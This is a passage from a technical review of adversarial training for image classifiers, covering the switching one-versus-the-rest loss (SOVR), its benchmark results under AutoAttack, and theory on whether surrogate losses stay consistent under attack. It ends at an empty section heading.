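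However, an attacker needs only a wrong prediction, not a confident one. When attacks on CIFAR-100 did not have to reach a meaningful level of confidence, the single-step version succeeded 93% of the time and the iterative version 99%. Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks, including PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, defeat the multi-class method.

Their malware experiments also show how logistic outputs can mask gradients. For 4.6% of the files, an ordinary network's output rounded to exactly 1, so the attack had no usable gradient. Fleshman and colleagues note that an attacker could avoid this by replacing the logistic output with a linear one, in effect attacking the logit.

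## Switching between cross-entropy and one-versus-the-rest

Logistic outputs alone give little protection against strong attacks, so Kanai and colleagues use OVR inside adversarial training. OVR enlarges the logit margins there, but a network trained with it on every image also overfits more. Their switching one-versus-the-rest loss (SOVR, ICML 2023) therefore applies OVR only to the images with the smallest logit margins and keeps cross-entropy for the others.

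### The algorithm

Each training step has four parts:

1. PGD perturbs every image in the batch to raise its cross-entropy, exactly as in AT.
2. The network computes the logit margin $m$ of each perturbed image.
3. The $M$ per cent of images with the smallest margins form the hard set $H$, and the rest form the easy set $E$.
4. Gradient descent updates the weights to reduce

$$L_{\mathrm{SOVR}} = \frac{1}{B}\Big[\sum_{(x,y) \in E} \mathrm{CE}(z(x'), y) + \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in H} \mathrm{OVR}(z(x'), y)\Big],$$

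where $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $x'$ is the perturbed image and $\lambda$ is the weight of OVR.

For CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, Kanai and colleagues use $M = 40$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so about 51 images in a batch of 128 get OVR. The hard set is always the same size because membership depends on an image's rank in its batch, not a fixed threshold. An image with a margin of 1 can therefore get OVR in one batch and cross-entropy in another. Misclassified images have negative margins, so they enter the hard set before correctly classified ones.

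The extra computation is negligible. Training needs the logits of the perturbed images anyway, and sorting 128 numbers takes almost no time compared with ten PGD steps through the network.

The attack maximises cross-entropy even for the hard images, which are then trained with OVR. This avoids a second round of PGD, but the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy may not maximise OVR. For instance, raising all the logits by the same amount increases OVR and leaves cross-entropy unchanged. SOVR therefore doesn't minimise the worst-case value of its own loss. Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for adversarial training, doesn't apply to its updates on hard images.

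Unlike GAIRAT and MAIL, SOVR doesn't shrink the weight of easy images. Each of them keeps the full weight it has in AT.

### One step on a batch of ten

Suppose a batch contains ten perturbed images with three possible classes. The table lists them in order of margin. With $M = 40$, the top four get OVR with a weight of 0.4. The "push" is the sum of the absolute gradients on the true logit and the largest other logit. It measures how fast gradient descent would widen the margin if it could move the logits directly.

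| Image | Logits (true, rival, third) | Margin | Loss applied | Loss | Push | Push under AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 2, −1 | −3 | 0.4 × OVR | 1.50 | 0.64 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0, 1, −1 | −1 | 0.4 × OVR | 0.93 | 0.49 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 × OVR | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2, 1, −1 | 1 | 0.4 × OVR | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 2, 0, −1 | 2 | CE | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 2, −1, −2 | 3 | CE | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
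| 7 | 3, −1, −2 | 4 | CE | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 3, −2, −3 | 5 | CE | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 4, −2, −3 | 6 | CE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4, −3, −3 | 7 | CE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Image 4 is the cat from the earlier examples. Its OVR loss is 1.75, so it adds 0.70 to the sum, twice its cross-entropy of 0.35, but the push on its margin falls from 0.55 to 0.34. The push on the two misclassified images falls by about two thirds. The batch's average loss is 0.40, compared with 0.57 under AT.

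One might expect the opposite from a method meant to focus on hard images. Kanai and colleagues say that OVR penalises these images strongly and moves them to larger margins, but they tuned $\lambda$ to values well below one in all four settings, which weakens the penalty. The free-logit model from the analysis of margin growth leads to the same conclusion, since with ten classes and $\lambda = 0.4$, OVR widens a margin faster than cross-entropy only once the margin exceeds about 5. The average margin under AT on CIFAR-10 was 3.66, and the hard set consists of the images with the smallest margins in each batch.

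In the example, weighted OVR pushes the third class down harder than cross-entropy does. Its gradient on that logit is 0.11 for all four hard images, while cross-entropy would give between 0.04 and 0.09. In a ten-class network, each image has eight such classes besides the true class and the most likely wrong one, and an attack can make the network predict any of them. SOVR may therefore gain robustness by pushing down the less likely wrong classes, although the example can't establish this, because in a real network all images share the same weights.

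Alternatively, a smaller weight on hard images may help by itself, for instance by leaving more capacity for the others. Applying cross-entropy with a weight of 0.4 to the same 40% of images would test this directly, but Kanai and colleagues don't report that control. They did vary $\lambda$ down to zero, but at zero the network trains only on the easy 60% of each batch and never on the hard images.

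### TSOVR

SOVR and TRADES both change the training objective, so one can't simply add one to the other. TSOVR puts the switching loss in the place where TRADES has cross-entropy, the term for clean images:

$$L_{\mathrm{TSOVR}} = \frac{1}{B}\Big[\sum_{(x,y) \in E} \mathrm{CE}(z(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in H} \mathrm{OVR}(z(x), y) + \beta \sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \parallel p(x')\big)\Big].$$

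The attack now searches for the perturbation that maximises the divergence, as in TRADES, and Kanai and colleagues set $\beta = 6$ for both methods. OVR widens margins on clean images, and the divergence term helps preserve them under perturbation.

For CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, TSOVR uses much more OVR than SOVR does. With $M = 80$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, only a fifth of the images keep cross-entropy. On the wide network, TSOVR applies OVR to fewer images than SOVR (20% instead of 30%) but with twice the weight. On CIFAR-100, both methods apply OVR to half the images, and TSOVR uses a slightly smaller weight.

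### Results under AutoAttack

Kanai and colleagues trained each method three times. Each cell gives the average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, then the average clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Dataset and network | AT | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 48.0 / 81.6 | 49.4 / 81.9 | 48.8 / 82.5 | 49.8 / 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.9 / 85.6 | 53.1 / 85.0 | 52.9 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 83.1 |
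| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 45.6 / 89.8 | 48.5 / 90.0 | 49.4 / 88.7 | 49.9 / 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 23.7 / 53.0 | 24.3 / 52.1 | 23.2 / 53.8 | 24.6 / 51.6 |

SOVR is more robust than AT in every setting, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and its clean accuracy stays within a point of AT's. It also beats all the weighted methods, of which EWAT comes closest on SVHN with 47.6%. Kanai and colleagues report that both leads are statistically significant at the 5% level, though with three runs per method, the lead over AT on CIFAR-100 is only narrowly significant.

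The comparison with TRADES is closer. TRADES is 0.9 points more robust than SOVR on SVHN, and SOVR's lead of 0.2 points on the wide network is within the variation between runs. SOVR leads by a full point only on CIFAR-100. A method can therefore do about as well without giving hard images special treatment.

TSOVR has the highest robust accuracy in all four settings, 0.4 to 1.4 points above TRADES, but its clean accuracy is 0.2 to 2.2 points lower. A larger $\beta$ in TRADES can also raise robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. Replacing cross-entropy in the clean term changes the balance between the two terms even if $\beta$ stays at 6, so some of TSOVR's gain may come from this change. Comparing several values of $\beta$ would show how much, but Kanai and colleagues report only one.

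The 24.3% robust accuracy reported for SOVR on CIFAR-100 seems to come from $\lambda = 0.5$, not the stated $\lambda = 0.6$. A separate comparison shows 24.3% for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 24.6% for $\lambda = 0.6$. With the stated value, SOVR would lead AT by 0.9 points instead of 0.6 and would match TSOVR.

### Combining SOVR with other techniques

Since SOVR changes only the loss, it can be used together with methods that change the optimiser or the data. Kanai and colleagues tested three on CIFAR-10:

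- **Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP)** shifts the network's weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss before it computes each update. Training then favours weights that tolerate small shifts.
- **Self-ensemble adversarial training (SEAT)** averages the weights that the network had at different points in training.
- **Synthetic data** adds one million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to the 50,000 real training images.

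| Technique and network | Loss | AutoAttack (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, WRN-34-10 | AT | 55.0 | 87.8 |
| | SOVR | 56.0 | 86.9 |
| | TRADES | 55.6 | 84.9 |
| | TSOVR | 56.4 | 84.9 |
| SEAT, WRN-32-10 | AT | 54.9 | 86.8 |
| | SOVR | 55.5 | 86.5 |
| Synthetic data, WRN-28-10 | AT | 59.3 | 88.5 |
| | TRADES | 60.1 | 86.1 |
| | SOVR | 60.9 | 88.1 |
| | TSOVR | 60.9 | 86.1 |

SOVR adds 1.0 point to AWP, 0.6 to SEAT and 1.6 to training with synthetic data. The gains don't shrink as the baseline gets stronger, which suggests the loss contributes something these techniques lack. But the techniques contribute more. On the same network, AWP raises AT from 51.9% to 55.0%, while SOVR alone raises it to 53.1%.

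The gain with synthetic data is less certain than it looks, because the AT runs in that comparison had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Kanai and colleagues also changed the maximum learning rate for SOVR in that comparison. They couldn't reproduce the published results for AWP and SEAT even with the original code, perhaps because they averaged several runs. The rows of this table are therefore best compared with each other, not with figures from the original papers.

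TSOVR with AWP uses $M = 100$, which applies OVR to every clean image, so there is no switching. The same seems to be true of TSOVR with synthetic data. These results support replacing cross-entropy with OVR in TRADES, but they aren't evidence for treating hard images separately. SOVR, however, did best with $M = 40$ when combined with AWP.

### How many images to switch

Kanai and colleagues tested whether switching matters by varying $M$ on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.4. The method is ordinary AT at $M = 0$ and uses OVR on every image at $M = 100$. They measured the average logit margin on perturbed training images, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the generalisation gap, which is the difference between training and test accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training.

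The average margin and the generalisation gap both grew steadily with $M$. Robust accuracy rose until $M = 40$ and then fell. Beyond that point, wider margins on the training images no longer carried over to the test images. Kanai and colleagues conclude that OVR on easy images causes overfitting.

They then fixed $M$ at 40 and varied $\lambda$, with similar results. Margins and the gap both grew with $\lambda$, while robust accuracy did not keep rising. Putting more weight on hard images thus also leads to overfitting. GAIRAT and MAIL failed through a different mechanism, since their margins on training images were small to begin with.

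$M$ and $\lambda$ don't seem to need careful tuning. Kanai and colleagues report that SOVR was at least comparable to AT for every tested value in the ranges $0 < M \le 100$ and $0 < \lambda \le 1$. They found OVR on all images inferior to SOVR, but at $M = 100$ every image gets the same loss, so $\lambda$ multiplies the whole loss and acts much like a change in the learning rate. A fair test of pure OVR would therefore tune the learning rate as well.

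These experiments also show that a large logit margin improves robustness only if it generalises to images the network has not seen. Setting $M = 100$ gives the largest average margin on training images, but not the best robustness.

### Margins and slopes

One objection is that a network can widen its margins just by scaling up its logits. Kanai and colleagues reply that SOVR's gradient norms stay close to AT's and that fewer images count as potentially misclassified, meaning that their margins are too small for the slope of their logits.

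This reply is convincing for CIFAR-10, where the margins did grow. On the other datasets there was almost no growth to explain:

| Dataset and network | $M$, $\lambda$ | Average margin, AT | Average margin, SOVR | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 40, 0.4 | 3.66 | 4.34 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 30, 0.4 | 6.96 | 8.56 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 50, 0.6 | 2.41 | 2.44 | 0.6 |
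| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 20, 0.2 | 7.55 | 7.59 | 2.9 |

The largest gain in robustness came with the smallest relative increase in the average margin. Kanai and colleagues argue that the averages understate the effect because the distributions have long tails, and that the histograms show more images with large margins under SOVR in every setting. But if more images have large margins and the average is unchanged, other images must have smaller ones. On SVHN, the share of potentially misclassified images fell, so the slopes at individual images may matter more there than the margins.

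For CIFAR-100, they also point to the number of classes. In their free-logit model, having a hundred classes favours cross-entropy and so narrows the gap between the two losses. A larger $\lambda$ can partly compensate, which is consistent with the improvement from 0.5 to 0.6.

SOVR also uses the logit margin to choose the hard images, and *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) provides independent support for this use. It examines robust networks in which images with small logit margins also tend to have small input margins, a property called margin consistency. In such networks, a threshold on the logit margin can identify images close to the decision boundary. The approach also works on ImageNet and for robustness to Euclidean perturbations. SOVR likewise compares images within a single network when it ranks each batch. The finding doesn't imply that a network with larger logit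 margins is more robust than another network, because each may have its own scale.

### Other attacks and larger perturbations

On both CIFAR datasets, SOVR is slightly less accurate than AT under PGD with cross-entropy, but more accurate under the stronger attacks and the gradient-free SPSA attack. Each cell gives AT's accuracy, then SOVR's, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | SPSA | AutoAttack |
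|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 52.5 / 50.9 | 50.0 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 57.7 | 48.0 / 49.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 55.1 / 54.5 | 54.0 / 55.2 | 60.8 / 61.6 | 51.9 / 53.1 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 50.6 / 50.7 | 47.7 / 52.5 | 55.7 / 60.7 | 45.6 / 48.5 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 27.7 / 27.4 | 25.6 / 26.1 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 23.7 / 24.3 |

(In the preprint's table of individual attacks, the clean accuracies for CIFAR-100 and SVHN have changed places. The clean figures given above come from its main table of results.)

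On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, SOVR's accuracy is only 1.5 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 4.5 points for AT. Gradient masking would instead produce high accuracy under PGD and a steep drop under AutoAttack, as with GAIRAT. Ordinary PGD is therefore a more reliable test of SOVR than of AT. The gap may be smaller for SOVR because OVR lowers the scores of unlikely classes further, so that cross-entropy concentrates the attack on the closest rival class.

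The results for AutoAttack's individual attacks support this. On CIFAR-10, SOVR did best of the compared methods against both targeted attacks, APGD and FAB, and better than AT and EWAT against Square Attack. Under the logit scaling attack, SOVR had the lowest accuracy on the smaller network, but that accuracy stayed above its AutoAttack result and did not necessarily fall as the multiplier increased, so this isn't a sign of masking either. Kanai and colleagues attribute SOVR's low rank in this test to the high PGD scores of the other methods.

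At perturbations larger than those used in training, the advantage shrinks. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack at 16/255, for networks trained at 8/255:

| Dataset and network | AT | MART | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 13.6 | 15 | 14.3 | 16.0 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 15.3 | 17 | 16.1 | 19.6 | 20.4 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
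| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

Kanai and colleagues conclude that SOVR also outperforms AT at larger budgets, which holds in three of the four settings. On SVHN, SOVR's 2.9-point gain over AT at 8/255 disappears at 16/255. TRADES beats SOVR in all four settings, by more than three points in two of them. MART's averages are also higher than SOVR's in all four, although the differences on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are within about one standard deviation of MART's results. TSOVR remains the best of the five methods, and most of its lead over AT comes from the TRADES part.

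### Tuning and learning rates

Kanai and colleagues tuned $M$ and $\lambda$ separately for each experimental setting, with a grid search for CIFAR-10 on the smaller network and a coarser search for the wide network, SVHN and CIFAR-100. They describe no separate validation set. The reported value, $M = 40$, also had the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the test set in their ablation, so the test set appears to have influenced the choice. Picking the best of many combinations favours SOVR a little, because AT has no comparable hyperparameters to tune, even though every method used early stopping on test-set robust accuracy.

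The learning rates differed as well. On both CIFAR-10 with the smaller network and SVHN, SOVR started at 0.05, while the other methods started at 0.1 on the former and 0.01 on the latter. Kanai and colleagues also tried 0.05 for the other methods and found it worse in both cases. They don't report how SOVR does at the other methods' rates, so we can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate in these two settings.

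AT and SOVR used the same initial learning rate of 0.1 on the wide network and on CIFAR-100, so SOVR's gains of 1.2 and 0.6 points in those settings are the cleanest estimates of the effect of switching the loss. Its gain of 2.9 points on SVHN may be partly due to a learning rate five times as high as AT's.

None of this suggests that the improvement is an artefact, since SOVR came out ahead in every setting and with every added technique, under attacks that had revealed weaknesses in other methods. But a gain of about one point is small enough for training details to matter, as the AT baselines in the MAIL and SOVR papers differ by more than that.

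### Later work

A brief search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no independent replication of SOVR and no method that extends it. Later comparisons of losses cover other methods. For example, *Does simple trump complex?* deals with losses based on the input margin.

Spratling and Schütt (2025), in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, cite SOVR among the losses proposed for adversarial robustness but do not test it. Their own high error margin loss (HEM) focuses on hard cases in a different way. It requires the true logit to exceed every other logit by a set margin $\mu$ and computes an error for each wrong class:

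$$e_k = \max(0,\; z_k - z_y + \mu).$$

For each image, HEM discards the errors below that image's mean error and averages the rest. It then averages over the images whose loss is above zero, which excludes images that already meet the margin. An older margin loss averages all the errors, including the zeros. Spratling and Schütt argue that this makes the loss so small late in training that the network stops learning before it classifies every image correctly.

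SOVR ranks images and then applies a loss to all the classes, whereas HEM also selects among the classes of each image. This selection could be a weakness if a targeted attack ends at a class that HEM ignored. On the other hand, training with a fixed margin does not keep enlarging logits that already meet it.

Over five datasets with three networks each, HEM's clean accuracy was on average about one point below cross-entropy's. HEM scored consistently higher than cross-entropy in a test with AutoAttack, but the test counted a perturbed image as a success if the network either classified it correctly or rejected it because of low confidence. These scores are therefore not robust accuracies and can't be compared with SOVR's. AutoAttack is also designed to cause wrong predictions without making them confident, so an attacker who knew about the rejection rule might succeed more often.

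Spratling and Schütt's criticism of cross-entropy applies to OVR as well. They compare two outputs of a four-class network, with the true class listed first. Logits of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a correct prediction, and logits of 0.6, 0.7, 0 and −3.5 give a wrong one. Yet cross-entropy is higher for the correct prediction, at 1.04 compared with 0.98, because a very low logit for one wrong class can outweigh another wrong class scoring above the true one. OVR also ranks them in the wrong order, and by a wider gap, with 2.67 for the correct prediction and 2.26 for the wrong one. SOVR selects its hard set by logit margin, which is 0.5 for the correct prediction and −0.1 for the wrong one, so it would rank the two correctly at that stage. But the OVR loss it then applies to the hard set would still decrease when the network lowers the logit of a class it is already unlikely to predict.

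## Whether minimising a loss yields a robust classifier

Training minimises a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy or OVR because gradient descent can't minimise the error rate itself, which is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a prediction changes. A surrogate is useful only if a small loss also means few errors. OVR is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the error rate. Kanai and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing OVR over a loss that acts only on the logit margin, which isn't consistent. But consistency here concerns errors on unperturbed inputs, not the errors under attack that a robust classifier has to avoid.

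### What consistency requires

Kanai and colleagues take their definition from Tong Zhang (2004), who calls the property infinite-sample consistency. Suppose an image is ambiguous, and class $k$ is the right label with probability $q_k$. A model that outputs the logits $z$ then has the expected loss

$$W(q, z) = \sum_k q_k\, \ell(z, k).$$

Predicting the most probable class gives the fewest errors. A loss is consistent if it is continuous and bounded below and if, for every $q$, logits that give a less probable class the highest score, even in a tie, can't bring $W$ arbitrarily close to its minimum.

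Take an image that shows a cat with probability 0.4, a dog with probability 0.3 and a truck with probability 0.3. The multiclass hinge loss on the logit margin $m$ is $\max(0, 1 - m)$. With equal logits, the margin is zero for every label and the expected loss is 1. If we raise the cat logit by an amount $a$ between 0 and 1, the expected loss becomes

$$0.4(1 - a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a,$$

so favouring the right answer increases the loss. No other logits do better. If the top class has probability $q_T$ and leads the second by $g$, its own hinge loss is at least $1 - g$ and that of every other label is at least $1 + g$. Therefore

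$$W \ge q_T(1 - g) + (1 - q_T)(1 + g) = 1 + (1 - 2q_T)\,g,$$

which is never below 1 when $q_T \le 0.4$. Equal logits minimise the hinge loss, and a three-way tie can't pick out the cat. The plain margin loss $-m$ has the same problem. When one class has a probability above one half, it also falls without limit as the logits grow, so it isn't bounded below.

Logistic OVR separates into one problem per class, and the best logit for each satisfies $\sigma(z_k) = q_k$. This gives $\log(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.41$ for cat and $\log(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$ for dog and truck. All three binary classifiers predict "no", but the cat still has the largest logit. Cross-entropy also ranks the cat first, by 0.29 compared with 0.44 under OVR. Consistency is therefore a reason to prefer OVR to a margin loss, but not to cross-entropy.

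The argument against the hinge loss applies only when no class has a probability above one half. If one does, $1 - 2q_T$ is negative and the hinge loss puts that class first. Most photographs in CIFAR-10 have a clear label, so the failure should rarely matter there. The consistency result also applies to OVR but not to SOVR, whose loss on an image depends on the rest of the batch.

Consistency also assumes that the model can represent any function. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) points out that consistency may fail for a smaller family of models, even with two classes and even if the family contains the best classifier.

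### Consistency under attack

For two classes, the label is $y = \pm 1$ and the sign of a single score $f(x)$ is the prediction. The adversarial error at $x$ is 1 if some allowed perturbation gives $y f(x + \delta) \le 0$, and 0 otherwise. A surrogate is adversarially consistent if driving its average worst-case value towards the minimum always drives the average adversarial error towards its own minimum. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, explain that the classical consistency proofs don't carry over because the ordinary error at $x$ depends only on $f(x)$, while the adversarial error depends on $f$ at every allowed $x + \delta$.

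Researchers usually begin with calibration, which concerns whether minimising a loss at each input separately yields a robust classifier. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, study linear models $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with a weight vector of length 1, under Euclidean perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$. The score $f(x)$ is the signed distance to the decision boundary, and an attack succeeds exactly when $y f(x) \le \varepsilon$.

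Suppose both labels are equally likely at some point. The adversarial error there is 1 if the score is 0, because the attack succeeds for both labels, and one half if the score is more than $\varepsilon$ from 0. But for any convex loss $\phi(y f(x))$, the average over the two labels, $\tfrac12(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha))$, is lowest at a score of $\alpha = 0$. The logistic loss, for example, averages 0.693 at 0 and 0.724 at ±0.5. Minimising a convex loss therefore moves the score to where the classifier is most vulnerable. Bao and colleagues use this to prove that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models.

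Some nonconvex losses are calibrated. One is the shifted ramp loss,

$$\phi(\alpha) = \min\{1, \max\{0, (1.6 - \alpha)/2\}\},$$

which averages 0.8 at a score of 0 but 0.65 at ±1, so it favours scores away from the boundary. In an illustration with perturbations of up to 0.1, 10.4% of the points lay within reach of the boundary after training with a shifted hinge loss and 1.2% after training with a shifted ramp loss.

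The negative result depends on inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. Bao and colleagues also show that convex losses can be calibrated if no input has label probabilities near one half (Massart's noise condition). This makes their objection to cross-entropy less serious for images with clear labels.

### From calibration to consistency

Awasthi and colleagues extend the negative result to the worst-case losses that adversarial training uses, $\max_\delta \phi(y f(x+\delta))$ with $\phi$ convex and decreasing. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, among other models. They also found an error in the original paper by Bao and colleagues, who have since withdrawn their claim that calibration implies consistency.

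Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for linear models, no continuous loss of this type, convex or not, is consistent on every data distribution. Their abstract omits the restriction to linear models, but their theorems include it. They also prove consistency for the $\rho$-margin loss, a ramp that falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of $\rho$, but they need two assumptions about the data. Some model in the family must have zero adversarial error, and the surrogate must reach its minimum within the family.

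A simulation by Awasthi and colleagues shows how much the assumptions matter. They placed the two classes on separate line segments, so that one linear classifier had no adversarial errors. Minimising the convex logistic and hinge losses gave adversarial errors of 7.6% and 7.0%. A ramp loss that was calibrated but did not meet the second assumption gave 7.8%, while a $\rho$-margin loss that met both assumptions gave zero.

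Using a more flexible model does not make convex losses adversarially consistent. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex margin loss has this property. In their counterexample, as described in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Each point is then equally likely to have either label, so a constant prediction is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

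A classifier could have a score of $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where its score is $-1/n$. As $n$ grows, all scores approach zero, and the worst-case convex loss approaches its minimum, $\phi(0)$. An attacker can move any positive example to the centre, where the prediction is negative, and the classifier gets the negative examples wrong even without an attack. Its adversarial error is therefore 100%, twice that of a constant prediction, even when its loss is almost optimal.

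Frank and Niles-Weed showed that, when the model can be any function, a loss $\phi$ avoids this if and only if the average $\tfrac12(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha))$ is lower at some score $\alpha$ than at zero. The $\rho$-margin loss meets this condition, but no convex loss does. This doesn't contradict the negative result of Awasthi and colleagues, because they allow only linear models.

The failure may also be rare in practice. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* calls the ball example "fairly atypical" and describes later work that links the consistency of the remaining losses to the uniqueness of the best adversarial classifier. The ball example has no unique best classifier, since always predicting "positive" is as good as always predicting "negative".

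### Whether the results cover OVR

All these theorems are about two classes, so none applies directly to OVR with more than two, but the ball example can be extended. Suppose only cats and dogs occur in the ball, with equal probability, and a model gives cat a logit of $1/n$, dog $-1/n$ and every other class $-n$, except at the centre, where the cat and dog logits are exchanged. As $n$ grows, the worst-case OVR loss approaches $2 \log 2$, the lowest expected loss any model can reach on these data. The adversarial error is again 100%, although 50% is possible. Multiclass OVR is therefore not adversarially consistent, and the same construction shows that cross-entropy, whose loss approaches $\log 2$, is not either.

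Theorists have begun to prove guarantees for classification with many classes. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds under attack for smoothed versions of "comp-sum" losses, a group that includes cross-entropy. These bounds limit the excess error within a given family of models in terms of the excess surrogate loss. OVR is not a comp-sum loss, because comp-sum losses depend only on differences between logits and OVR also depends on their overall level. Even for the losses they cover, the bounds apply to a modified training objective and not to ordinary adversarial training.

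OVR and cross-entropy are both consistent on clean data, but neither is consistent under attack without further assumptions. Consistency therefore does not explain SOVR's better results under AutoAttack.

### Attackers who maximise the wrong quantity

In adversarial training, the attack is also chosen to maximise the surrogate loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a mistake. The surrogate is an upper bound on the classification error, so maximising it need not increase the error, even though minimising it can reduce the error.

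Their example compares two outputs of a network with $K$ classes, of which the first is correct. With ten classes, one output could have probabilities of 0.11 for the first class, 0.09 for the second and 0.10 for each of the others. The prediction is correct and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The other could have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 for the first two classes and zero for the rest. This prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker maximising cross-entropy who could reach either output would choose the first and miss the adversarial example.

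Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class $j$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises $z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$, and then keeps the one with the highest value across all $j$. If that value is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if it is negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting image, so the game is no longer zero-sum because the two players optimise different quantities.

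This attack, called BETA (best targeted attack), resembles the targeted attacks in AutoAttack. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA left accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's. However, the equivalence with the true adversarial error holds only if the search finds the global maximum, which gradient steps can't guarantee in a deep network. BETA also needs a separate search for every wrong class, so training requires a lot of computation.

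Training with BETA did not clearly produce more robust networks. With ResNet-18 and ten attack steps, Robey and colleagues measured 44.3% accuracy under APGD and 85.4% clean accuracy at the best checkpoint, compared with 44.4% and 83.7% for standard adversarial training (AT). By the last checkpoint, accuracy under ten-step PGD had fallen from 46.7% to 39.9% for AT but only from 45.7% to 45.4% for BETA. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because AT's accuracy at that checkpoint was higher under APGD (42.6%), which is normally the stronger attack.

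Minimising the worst-case cross-entropy can guarantee some robustness, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they say that the usual formulation voids all guarantees. A misclassified image has $p_y \le \tfrac12$ and so a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the attack finds the true maximum, the adversarial error rate is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 would guarantee an error rate of about 10% or less. The bound becomes useless once the average loss reaches 0.69, and PGD can underestimate the worst-case loss.

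The non-zero-sum formulation does not fully restore the guarantees either, because the mismatch it fixes arises only with three or more classes. With two classes, cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so maximising cross-entropy and minimising the margin give the same perturbation. The formulation then reduces to ordinary adversarial training, and the ball example still applies.

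SOVR changes only the defender's loss. The attacker still uses cross-entropy, a choice that Robey and colleagues criticise, so one could combine SOVR with their change to the attacker's loss.

### Where training ends in a linear model

Consistency concerns the minimum of the loss, but cross-entropy has no minimum when a model can classify all its training data correctly. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, and the resulting classifier depends on the direction in which they grow. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency towards a particular direction its implicit bias.

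For linear models with two classes, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to $c$, the adversarial logistic loss is

$$\sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i + c \lVert w \rVert_1}\big).$$

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) assumes that some linear classifier classifies every training point correctly under every allowed perturbation. It proves that the direction of $w$ under gradient descent then converges to the robust maximum-margin direction, the unit vector that maximises the smallest value of $y_i\, w \cdot x_i - c \lVert w \rVert_1$. The theorem holds for any constant step size, whereas Li, Fang and colleagues had proved this in 2020 for step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension.

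One of their datasets shows the effect of the bias. It has two points of the same class, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), with $c = ¼$. The attacker can cancel the second coordinate of the first point, so the robust direction is (1, 0), with a robust margin of 0.25. Training without an attack tends to the direction (0.89, 0.45), which also relies on the second coordinate and has a robust margin of 0.22.

Convergence on this dataset is very slow. The distance to the limiting direction eventually shrinks like $\log \log t / \log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, which is about 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after $10^{12}$. The loss can also stay high for a long time. For any number of steps $T$, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which no constant step size brings the loss at step $T$ below a fixed positive level. Their dataset is an atypical worst case, with a single training point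 that has an enormous number of features too small to survive the attack.

### What this means for changing the loss

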